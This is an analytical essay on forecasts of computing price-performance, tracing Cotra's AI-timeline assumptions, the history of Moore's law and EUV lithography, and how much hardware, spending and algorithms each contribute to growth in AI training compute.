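Some forecasters have built a ceiling into their projections. In the most influential example, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when the computing needed to train a transformative AI system would become affordable. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and that this number would double every 2.5 years until it reached a cap of 10²⁴. That takes a little over 21 doublings, or about 53 years, so price-performance would reach the cap in 2078. Kurzweil more boldly projected another 100 years of doubling, according to Communications of the ACM, with a jump to a new technology every couple of decades.

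*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes the reasoning behind the 2.5-year doubling time. Price-performance had doubled only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of hardware, so it seemed wrong to base a forecast for the next five decades on one slow decade. Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, also looked like a return to faster progress. Cotra considered these numbers the least reliable in the report, had not interviewed any hardware experts, and expected the forecast to become much less certain after about 2040.

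A 2022 tournament produced a slower forecast. About 30 of its 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted the lowest price of computing in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar calculated in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median answers implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5. The forecasters gave sensible reasons for pessimism, including physical limits and a possible war over Taiwan, but some worked from old prices and predicted future prices higher than those already on offer.

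The table starts every forecast from Cotra's 4×10¹⁷ in 2025, to show the effect of the doubling time alone.

| Doubling time | Basis | Operations per dollar in 2050 | Reaches 10²⁴ in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, chips sold in 2023–25 | 10²² | 2061 |
| 2.5 years | Cotra | 4×10²⁰ | 2078 |
| 4.1 years | Median superforecaster | 3×10¹⁹ | 2112 |
| 7.5 years | Slow end of the superforecasters' range | 4×10¹⁸ | 2184 |

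How accurate the forecasts look in 2026 depends on how the price is measured. Cotra's original figure assumed a company that rents chips at ordinary rates and uses a third of their peak speed. On those terms, an H100 at $2.74 an hour in October 2026 does about 4×10¹⁷ sixteen-bit operations per dollar, or about 5×10¹⁷ per 2020 dollar. Cotra projected 5.3×10¹⁷ for 2026. The match is partly luck, because the same chip was much cheaper to rent a year earlier.

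In 2022 Cotra raised the starting point almost tenfold, to 3.8×10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025, arguing that chips were better than expected, large companies paid a half or a third of the ordinary rent, and they now used about half of the chips' peak speed. That path reaches 5×10¹⁸ in 2026, while the superforecasters' median reaches about 10¹⁸. Buying an H100 for $30,000 and running it at half speed for five years gives about 2.4×10¹⁸, which is between the two. Running it at full speed gives a figure close to Cotra's. All of these calculations use the same chip, yet they differ by a factor of eleven, or almost nine years of progress at Cotra's rate. Because the definition matters this much, six years of data cannot show whose level was right.

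The forecast rates are easier to compare, and Cotra's has been more accurate so far. Performance per dollar at fixed precision has doubled about every 2 to 2.5 years on datacentre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates a faster rate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, and its 90 per cent interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, excludes both forecasts. But Cotra expected one-off gains in the decade after the forecast, such as shorter number formats and memory closer to the processor, and much of the recent progress has come from them. Predicting those gains correctly is weak evidence that the forecast will hold in the 2040s.

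The later part of Cotra's path also needs a change of technology. With electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the central estimate of the limit for CMOS is about 10²² sixteen-bit operations per dollar, which Cotra's forecast passes in about 2061. Reaching 10²⁴ would require a successor to CMOS, much cheaper energy, or both.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objects mainly to the use of a single number for the rate of progress. Its author thought that a doubling every three or four years, or slower, was more likely, and gave a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up within 20 years and keep up the faster pace for another 30. A fixed rate leaves this uncertainty out of the final dates. One commenter pointed out that including it would make both early and late dates more likely.

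Another commenter argued that cost sets a limit. If the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, a single factory will cost more than the world's entire output by about 2080. But this estimate also extrapolates an exponential, so it can be as unreliable as the trend it is meant to limit. Factory costs have lately doubled only about every ten years. At that pace, with the economy doubling every 24 years, a factory would not cost more than world output until the 2230s.

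There are few newer public forecasts, and most are about graphics cards for games. In *What will be the average top price performance*, 45 people on the forecasting website Metaculus predicted how much performance per dollar the best card would offer on a graphics benchmark. Their median was 68 points per dollar, and they gave a 2 per cent chance to a result below 40, which is what happened. The superforecasters had instead been too pessimistic about AI chips, so a forecast for one kind of chip is a poor guide to the other. A later Metaculus question, *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024), is about a card sold at the end of 2030. The median is 236, or about 2.4 times the performance of a 2023 card if that card counts as 100. That would be slow progress, but only six people have answered.

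Results from the 2022 tournament give a reason not to expect much more from expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the first 38 questions to be settled. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. Neither the superforecasters nor the specialists individually beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that their combined forecasts did. Those questions covered about three years. Nobody has a comparable record for 30-year forecasts, and the tournament's long-range question about the price of computing will not be settled until 2050.

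## Why do planners stake decades of work on the trend?

Some technologies take decades to develop, so the people who start them have to guess what computing will cost when they finish. Hernandez is right that people at the US defence research agency measured the trend early and planned by it, although documents from the time show less foresight than people later remembered. But planners have seldom committed decades of funding at once. The light source used to make today's leading chips took 33 years to reach a product, and its backers funded it a few years at a time.

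### What people wrote down at the time

J. C. R. Licklider described something like the internet before Moore published his law. He was a psychologist who took charge of computing research at ARPA (now DARPA) in 1962. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined "thinking centers" 10 or 15 years ahead that would do the work of libraries and connect by wire to each other and to individual users. He reached this idea without extrapolating prices. A large computer cost too much for one person, so he wanted many people to share it. Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, "unless things change markedly, billions of dollars", so he proposed to leave most of it in books.

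The best evidence for Hernandez's claim comes from Lawrence Roberts, who later ran the same office and developed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In April 1969 Roberts wrote an internal government forecast of computing technology, and he described its main result in IEEE Spectrum (1974). He compared computers introduced between 1955 and 1969 and found that performance per dollar rose 56% a year, doubling every 19 months. The cost of sending data over leased telephone lines fell much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 22 years.

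That difference was the economic case for the ARPANET's design. Computers send data in bursts, at peak rates 10 to 100 times the average, so a line reserved for one user is idle most of the time. The ARPANET cut data into small addressed packets, and a minicomputer at each junction forwarded them, so many users could share a line. This design needs more computing but less line capacity, so it saves money once computing is cheap enough. On Roberts's graph, the two costs crossed in 1969, the year work on the ARPANET began.

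The curves cross so neatly partly because Roberts had hindsight. He knew the growth rate in 1969, but he set the height of the computing curve with measurements from machines introduced between 1970 and 1974. He next forecast that satellite links would keep the cost of networks falling. From five generations of satellite, one of which did not yet exist, he estimated that the links were improving by about 41 per cent a year, though he called the estimate crude. This forecast was less successful, as optical fibre ended up carrying most long-distance data.

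In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Alan Kay, who worked on personal computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, recalled deciding in 1968 that a computer for children had to be as small as a notebook. He then used projections by Moore and Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, to estimate when that would be possible, and concluded that it would take about 20 years. Speaking more than 20 years later, he said the projections had been wrong by only a few per cent.

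That can't be true of the yearly doubling Moore had published. In 1975 he revised it, predicting that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. If the slower rate began somewhere between 1975 and 1980, extending the original curve to 1988 would have given a figure 16 to 90 times too high. Kay may have had other projections in mind, but he probably remembers them as more accurate than they were.

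Kay's written forecasts are better evidence. In *a brief summary of my thoughts about Xerox's future in the info-biz* (1978), he sent his employer an update of a paper he had written in 1971. In *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer* (1977), he used rates of progress in microelectronics to predict that in about a decade many people would own a notebook-size computer as capable as a large computer of 1977. Notebook computers went on sale in the late 1980s, but most people didn't own one until considerably later.

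Xerox founded PARC in 1970 to prepare office products for the 1980s, when it expected growth in copiers to slow, according to Butler Lampson's memoir *Personal distributed computing* (1988). In *Why Alto*, Lampson (1972) proposed building 10 to 30 copies of a personal computer called the Alto, at about $10,500 each. He argued that the Alto would demonstrate the group's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers if they were correct, and that if they were wrong, "we can find out why". Spending this much per machine, instead of waiting for prices to fall, was meant to let PARC learn in 1973 what ordinary buyers would want in the 1980s.

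According to *A discussion of the origins of PARC's Alto system*, the Alto's designer, Chuck Thacker, correctly predicted that the machine's $7,000 of memory would cost $35 by the early 1980s, a 200-fold fall in about ten years. Lampson's memo contains no price forecast, but Lampson put memory at only a third of the Alto's cost, or about $3,500, which makes the $7,000 figure doubtful. Even from $3,500, the fall would be 100-fold.

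Moore had less foresight than his reputation suggests. In 1964 he heard Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predict that a single wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates by 1974, and thought it "ridiculous", according to *Moore on Moore*. A year later his own graph pointed in the same direction. He later called the result a lucky extrapolation, and in 2005 he said he could see only a decade or so ahead. Kay and Thacker also looked 10 to 20 years ahead. These documents support Hernandez's view that a price trend was useful to planners, but none describes a 30- or 40-year investment based on it.

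### Thirty-three years to a new light source

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, took that long. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In the mid-1980s they used mercury lamps with wavelengths of around 400 nanometres. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, tried a far shorter wavelength. He had read about new mirrors, made of many thin layers, that could reflect extreme-ultraviolet light, and he used them to project the first EUV images.

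Kinoshita presented his results in 1986 to a "highly skeptical" audience, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the Dutch machine maker ASML. Soon afterwards Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California gave a similar talk, and the reception was so hostile that he vowed never to discuss the subject again. A week later a manager at Bell Labs called him and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund the research.

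By the mid-1990s Intel needed a successor to the light sources already in development. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, an article by the optics society SPIE, describes how Intel's research director, John Carruthers, proposed betting a billion dollars on EUV. Andy Grove, who ran the company, pounded the table in anger, but Moore saw no alternative and Grove gave in. Intel was spending to keep the trend going. It sold leading-edge chips at high prices, and its managers feared what would happen if the trend stopped.

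Government budget cuts in 1996 also threatened the laboratories' programme. In 1997 Intel formed a company called EUV LLC with two other chipmakers, AMD and Motorola. They agreed to pay $250 million over three years, enough to cover all the laboratories' costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) records that the three years became six. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) puts the final spending at over $270 million.

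ASML started its own programme in 1997 and joined the Americans in 1999. Jos Benschop, who led the work, expected volume production in 2006, but that year ASML shipped its first two prototypes, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. It delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019, 13 years after Benschop's date for volume production.

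Most of the delay came from the light source. Nearly every material absorbs extreme-ultraviolet light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light, so only 1.4 per cent is left after a dozen reflections, and the source has to be very bright. ASML's suppliers produced the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, using two pulses for each droplet. A factory needed a source of about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. For several years the sources produced only a few watts, and in 2013 they had just passed ten.

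By then ASML was struggling to pay for the work. In 2012 it asked its customers to invest, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 per cent of the company, a stake worth about €3.9 billion at the price Intel paid. The three also promised €1.38 billion towards ASML's research from 2013 to 2017, including €829 million from Intel, according to Semiconductor Digest. ASML then bought Cymer, the company developing the light source, for $2.5 billion. Works in Progress reports one estimate that the whole industry had spent over $20 billion on EUV by 2014, five years before it had a product.

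The American companies that backed EUV signed up for three years and ASML's customers for five. No backer in 1986 or 1997 agreed to wait until 2019, although a CSET study of the researchers behind EUV calls the project a 30-year race and concludes that such technologies need large amounts of patient private capital. Each group could see a working experiment or machine before it paid, and the first industrial stage cost little more than 1 per cent of what the industry had spent by 2014.

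The delay was still expensive. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year on money spent in 1997 needs $2.40 back for each dollar if the product arrives in 2006, but $8.10 if it arrives in 2019. Few companies could have justified the project in 1997 had they known it would take until 2019. ASML's competitors had dropped out by then, so it earned the money back as the only seller of machines that cost well over $100 million each.

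Moore's law survived the 13 years because chipmakers found a way to keep shrinking circuits without EUV. Around 2000 Nikon, then a leading maker of lithography machines, tried to move from light of 193 nanometres to 157, which required lenses made of a brittle crystal. The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this before Nikon gave up in 2005. Meanwhile, Burn Lin of TSMC had suggested keeping the 193-nanometre light and putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. This and repeated exposures allowed manufacturers to make smaller circuits, so the number of transistors showed little sign that EUV, the industry's main long-term plan, was behind schedule.

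### A schedule that rivals could share

A lithography machine is useless without compatible design software, light-sensitive coatings and masks to hold the pattern. Other companies make most of these, and they have to start work years before they can sell anything. If a new process needs ten such products, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready in a given year, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 per cent. Suppliers therefore gain a great deal from agreeing on a date.

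In 1992, American chip companies began publishing a joint roadmap that listed how small features should be in each future year and which problems had no known solution. The roadmap became international at the end of the decade. Suppliers could use it to decide when to have a product ready, and a chipmaker that fell behind schedule could expect to lose customers to rivals that met it. *Moore’s Law, past and future* treats the law as a plan that chipmakers and their suppliers organised themselves around, which helped to make it come true.

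The pace Moore chose was also useful, partly because companies could meet it. *Moore on Moore* argues that a faster schedule would have led companies to attempt things they could not make, while a slower one would have given customers too little reason to buy new chips, leaving sales too small to pay for the next round.

It is hard to measure how much of the trend the roadmap caused, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without it. But its failures show that a shared date can persuade people to invest at the same time without ensuring that the technology will work or be worth buying. Editions from the early 2000s projected that clock speeds would pass 10 GHz by about 2010, but heat kept them below half of that. The customers who invested in ASML in 2012 were also paying for machines to handle wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, which they expected to make chips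 cheaper, but the industry later dropped that plan.

The companies ended the international roadmap with its 2015 edition. The number of manufacturers at the leading edge had fallen from 19 in 2001 to four, and those four could tell ASML and other suppliers what they needed directly, without publishing it. The goal had also become less clear. As long as smaller transistors were automatically faster and cheaper, one number could guide the whole industry. Once that stopped being true, the makers of phones, sensors and data-centre chips wanted different improvements. The engineering society IEEE still forecasts where the technology is going in a successor roadmap, but the big companies rely on it less to decide when to invest.

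They still share some of the risk. In September 2026 Samsung joined an industry project to develop larger masks for High NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machines (ASML, 2026). Those machines have kept closer to schedule than the first generation. In 2022 ASML expected customers to use them for volume production in 2025, and Intel had begun by July 2026, for certain layers of some of its processors (ASML, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026).

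### Colliders, telescopes and secret keys

People outside the chip industry plan on the trend but cannot influence it. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the computing budget is roughly flat, so the experiments can analyse more data only if each franc buys more computing. An upgrade of CERN's main collider, due to start running around 2030, will produce far more data than today's machine.

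CERN's physicists have had to change their plans because ordinary processors are improving more slowly. ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments, now compares its future needs with budgets that buy 10 to 20 per cent more computing each year. Over ten years that gives 2.6 to 6.2 times as much, whereas the old rate of doubling every two years would have given 32 times as much. For decades, the experiments could count on new machines to run their millions of lines of code, written for ordinary processors, faster. They have since rewritten important parts to run on GPUs. Two of them, CMS and LHCb, have used GPUs since 2022 to help decide which collisions to keep.

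Radio astronomers face a more permanent choice, because they have to build the dishes years before they buy most of the computers. For a fixed total collecting area, many small dishes see more of the sky at once than a few large ones but need far more computing. In 2004 the astronomer Tim Cornwell calculated the extra computing for the planned Square Kilometre Array. Halving the width of each dish means four times as many dishes and 16 times as many pairs of dishes to compare. The wider view requires four times as many samples from each pair, and correcting its distortions takes another factor of four, so the computing grows 256-fold. That is eight doublings, which Cornwell equated to 12 years of Moore's law at one doubling every 18 months. At one doubling every four years, it would be 32 years. If computers improve more slowly than expected, an observatory can start with simpler images and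 add computers later, but it can't easily change its dishes.

Cryptographers plan for the opposite danger, that computing will become too cheap. An attacker who tries every possible secret key needs twice as long for each extra bit in the key. In 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul proposed a rule for choosing the length. They assumed that a 56-bit key was adequate in 1982, that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The required length is then

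bits = 56 + (year − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

For 2030 this gives 93 bits. If computing per dollar had doubled only every four years since 1982, 73 bits would be enough. But the extra 20 bits add almost no work for the user, while a key that is too short exposes every message it protects, including old ones that an attacker has stored. Lenstra and Verheul therefore had little reason to worry about assuming too fast a trend. They were even more cautious about systems such as RSA, which attackers can break with better mathematics as well as faster machines.

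### When waiting beats starting

A fast trend also raises the question of when to begin a long calculation. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, gave a half-joking answer that is mathematically sound. (A footnote admits that they wrote it in two days.) Suppose a job would take T years on a computer bought today, and that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every d years. Someone who waits s years before buying a computer finishes after

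total time = s + T × 2^(−s/d)

The first term grows by one year for every year of waiting. At the start, the second shrinks by T × ln 2/d for each year of waiting. Waiting therefore pays only if T is greater than d/ln 2. With the 18-month doubling that Gottbrath and colleagues assumed, the threshold is about 2.2 years, or 26 months. For longer jobs, the best wait is

s = (d/ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2/d)

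After that wait, the job takes d/ln 2 years to run, however long it would have taken if started immediately. A 41-month job, for example, finishes soonest if its owner waits a year, then buys a computer and runs the job for 26 months. This saves just over three months.

The table applies the formula to a job that would take ten years on today's machine. The last column shows the time for someone who instead rents computers, spends the same amount every year and always moves the job to the newest hardware. That person finishes after (d/ln 2) × ln(1 + T × ln 2/d) years.

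| Doubling time | Longest job worth starting at once | Best wait for a ten-year job | Total time with the wait | Total time if renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 6.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 years | 5.8 years | 3.2 years | 8.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 7.5 years | 10.8 years | none | 10 years | 7.1 years |

The argument for waiting depends on having to choose one machine and keep it. A renter who can move the job to another machine should always start now, as long as rents keep falling with the trend. Rents didn't follow the trend in 2026, and anyone who had postponed a project in late 2025 to rent an H100 more cheaply would have paid more.

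A wrong guess about the doubling time does limited damage here. Suppose a job would take five years if started now. Someone who expects computing to double every 18 months would wait 1.8 years before starting. If the doubling time turned out to be four years, they would finish after 5.5 years instead of five. Someone who expects four years when the true figure is 18 months would start at once and finish in five years, when waiting would have let them finish in four. The person who waits can also check prices every few months and start early if prices stop falling.

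The rule reached working scientists. *Computational Asteroseismology* cites it when discussing what to build after a specialised parallel computer for studying stars. Processors had become four times as fast within about three years of that machine's design, so 16 new ones could replace it. *Simulations* (2012) includes the same calculation under the heading "When not to compute", but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The rule also ignores what people learn from early results, and it can't work for everybody, because if all customers waited for better computers, chipmakers would have no sales to pay for developing them.

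### Planning without knowing the exponent

A lasting trend favours work that keeps its value while computing gets cheaper, such as basic research, large data collections and telescope dishes, all of which become more useful with better computers. It hurts anyone who buys hardware early, as the builders of the star-studying computer found. It also reduces the value of making software efficient, for the same reason that it made most specialised chips a poor investment. Making a program run twice as fast gains only as much as one doubling of hardware speed, so careful programming is more valuable after a slowdown.

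Someone unsure of the rate should plan for both fast and slow growth, not just the middle of the range. Suppose doubling times of two and four years are equally likely. Over 20 years, computing per dollar would rise about 1,000-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. A planner who assumes a three-year doubling time would expect about 100-fold, which is off by a factor of at least three either way. The average of the two outcomes is about 530-fold, but planning for it would not help a project that fails if the gain is only 32-fold. A project that needs a 100-fold gain would become practical in about 13 years at the fast rate and 27 at the slow one, so it's better to plan for both dates than for one in between.

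The safer assumption depends on which mistake would do more harm. CERN needs cheap computing, so it should budget for the slow rate. The cryptographers Lenstra and Verheul were right to assume a fast rate because they feared cheap computing. Longtermists who want safeguards ready before cheap computing makes some dangerous AI capability possible are in the same position as the cryptographers, so assuming the slow rate is riskier for them, even if that rate is more likely.

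When a project has to start before anyone can know the rate, its backers can fund it as the industry funded EUV, starting with the research that takes longest and costs least and leaving the expensive equipment until later. They should also keep several approaches going for as long as they can afford to. The EUV researchers began with six candidate approaches and compared them every six months. ASML now sells the tin-plasma light source, which the researchers ranked last at first.

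## Does the hardware trend still matter when spending and algorithms drive AI?

For the largest AI models, the hardware trend matters much less than it used to. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a seventh of the growth in the effective computing used to train them. The rest comes from higher spending and from methods that need fewer operations. But spending is more than tripling every year, which cannot continue, and once that growth slows, the size of training runs will again depend mainly on the price of computing. The hardware trend therefore matters little if AI transforms the world by the early 2030s, but a great deal if that takes several decades.

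### One year's growth

Forecasters often measure AI progress in "effective compute", the number of operations used to train a model, adjusted for how efficiently its methods use them. If better methods reach the same ability with a third of the operations, effective compute triples. Over a year,

growth in effective compute = growth in operations per dollar × growth in spending × growth in algorithmic efficiency

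The hardware and spending figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The algorithmic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which puts the combined effect of better training techniques and better data at a factor of three per year.

| Source of growth | Growth in one year | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49-fold | about 15% |
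| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | about 45% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | about 40% |
| Effective compute | 15.6-fold | 100% |

Hardware and spending together increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for leading language models since 2020. If chips stopped getting cheaper and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 10.5-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months instead of every three.

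Hernandez knew in 2020 that spending had overtaken hardware. In 2018 he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. A doubling every two years would have given eightfold growth over those six years. Before 2012, the computing used had grown at about the pace of Moore's law, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) recall in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*.

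Growth has since slowed to about half that yearly multiple. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4×10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a larger run may be missing.

Part of the growth in spending comes from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't buy extra chips to compensate, training compute will grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of fivefold.

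Hardware already matters more for the industry as a whole than for the leading developers. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance rose 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year, and improved price-performance accounted for more than two-fifths of the growth in computing power. The leading developers can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but only up to a limit.

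### The error that moved Cotra's dates

Cotra's 2020 report gave central dates for transformative AI in the 2050s. In 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the report's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison with newer data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but algorithmic efficiency had improved by about 200 per cent a year, compared with the 30 per cent Cotra assumed. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the projected 3.6-fold.

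Changing the algorithmic figure alone raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold, which closes more than three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, could account for the rest. Changing the hardware figure has much less effect. Replacing Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years with the 1.7 years that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 raises growth only from 3.6-fold to 4.1-fold.

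Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years. Faster hardware would shorten that to 20 years, and faster algorithms would shorten it to 13. Crox's update of Tom Davidson's later model moved its forecast date to about 2030, though part of that shift came from a new estimate of how much research AI could already do.

Cotra's low figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez's own work. Hernandez and Brown had found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress on a transformative system because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has yet done. Later research suggested the opposite, as it found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than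 on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

Another input that looks weak is Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. It rests partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a reader's objection that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Cotra allowed for a tenfold error either way, which equals about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples annually.

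The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down, so the issue "didn't end up mattering very much". His argument is good if the forecasts that AI will arrive soon are right. Effective compute grows a thousandfold in two and a half years at today's pace, which would take 20 years at the old hardware rate.

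### Algorithms need computers too

Anthropic's models are strong evidence that algorithms matter. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

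Outside estimates also suggest that algorithms contribute more than hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, and estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Using this figure instead of threefold lowers hardware's share of the growth in effective compute from about 15 per cent to 12.

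But Anthropic also used a lot of computing to make this progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending has been growing fourfold a year. A purchased H100 provides 2.4×10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $42 million, or roughly 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly bill. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, but developers also need computing for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

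The answer depends on how much algorithmic progress would slow if the supply of computing grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a pessimistic estimate. It looks at the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Both this length and OpenAI's total research computing have grown roughly exponentially, and in the paper's model their growth rates are proportional. Under that model, if computing grew 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, task length would take about four times as long to double. However, because both have risen steadily over the same few years, the data can't establish how task length would respond if computing grew more slowly.

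Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for software. It argues against the objection that AI systems doing AI research would soon run short of computing power for their experiments, though it describes its methods as rough. If the argument is right, algorithms could improve rapidly even on a fixed stock of chips, and the hardware trend would matter even less.

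Many algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that a method may save hardly any computing in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, may illustrate this. They trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, with combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold.

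Scale is only one possible explanation, because the experiment also left out private methods and later stages of training. But if some methods help only in large runs, the three parts of effective compute aren't independent, and part of the gain listed under algorithms in the table should be credited to the chips and money that made those runs possible.

### When spending stops multiplying

If Anthropic's computing bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would exceed today's world output by the middle of 2032. Spending across the industry could keep growing a little longer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecasts over $1 trillion in 2027, which is about 0.8 per cent of world output. If that spending then grew 1.7-fold a year, it would pass 10 per cent in less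 than five years.

Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, training compute can grow only slightly faster than price-performance. In a 2022 projection, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep doubling every six months for another 8 to 18 years, then slow to its pace before deep learning, doubling about every 20 months.

How long the fast growth lasts depends on the hardware trend. When computing gets cheaper quickly, developers need less extra money each year to keep up the pace, so they can keep it up for longer. If computing took 12 years to become ten times cheaper, the fast growth would last about 8 years. If it took 7 years, and specialised chips helped, the fast growth would last 12 years, and if it took only 4 years, the fast growth would last 18. Epoch AI put 75 per cent of its weight on the slowest case. At the rate it has measured since 2023, chips become ten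 times cheaper in just under six years, which suggests that the fast growth will end in the mid-2030s or later, if investors remain willing to pay.

The projection has been fairly accurate so far. Its median path puts the largest training run of 2026 at about 3×10²⁶ to 7×10²⁶ operations, depending on the month, and GPT-6 Astra is slightly above that range. But Epoch AI called it a projection rather than a prediction, mainly because Moore's law might break down too. If it did, growth in training compute would fall below its earlier rate of a doubling every 20 months.

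The next table shows how much depends on hardware after the return. It gives the time developers would need to repeat five years of today's growth, roughly a 3,000-fold increase in training compute, if spending grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Price-performance doubles every | Yearly growth in training compute | Time to grow 3,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.06-fold | 11 years |
| 2 years | 1.46-fold | 21 years |
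| 4 years | 1.22-fold | 40 years |
| Never | 1.03-fold | about 270 years |

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar result. It argues that funding can't sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that without that success, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. The long-run hardware trend is therefore one of the most important things to forecast for anyone who thinks today's methods will fall short of transformative AI.

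Algorithms might keep improving quickly during such a period. If they still tripled efficiency every year, hardware would account for only about a quarter of the growth in effective compute, even after spending slowed. But an earlier CSET report found that gains in hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in the growth of computing use.

### Longer waits for bigger machines

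Growth in AI computing power may slow before funding runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning an AI project and deploying the result. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, and building a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

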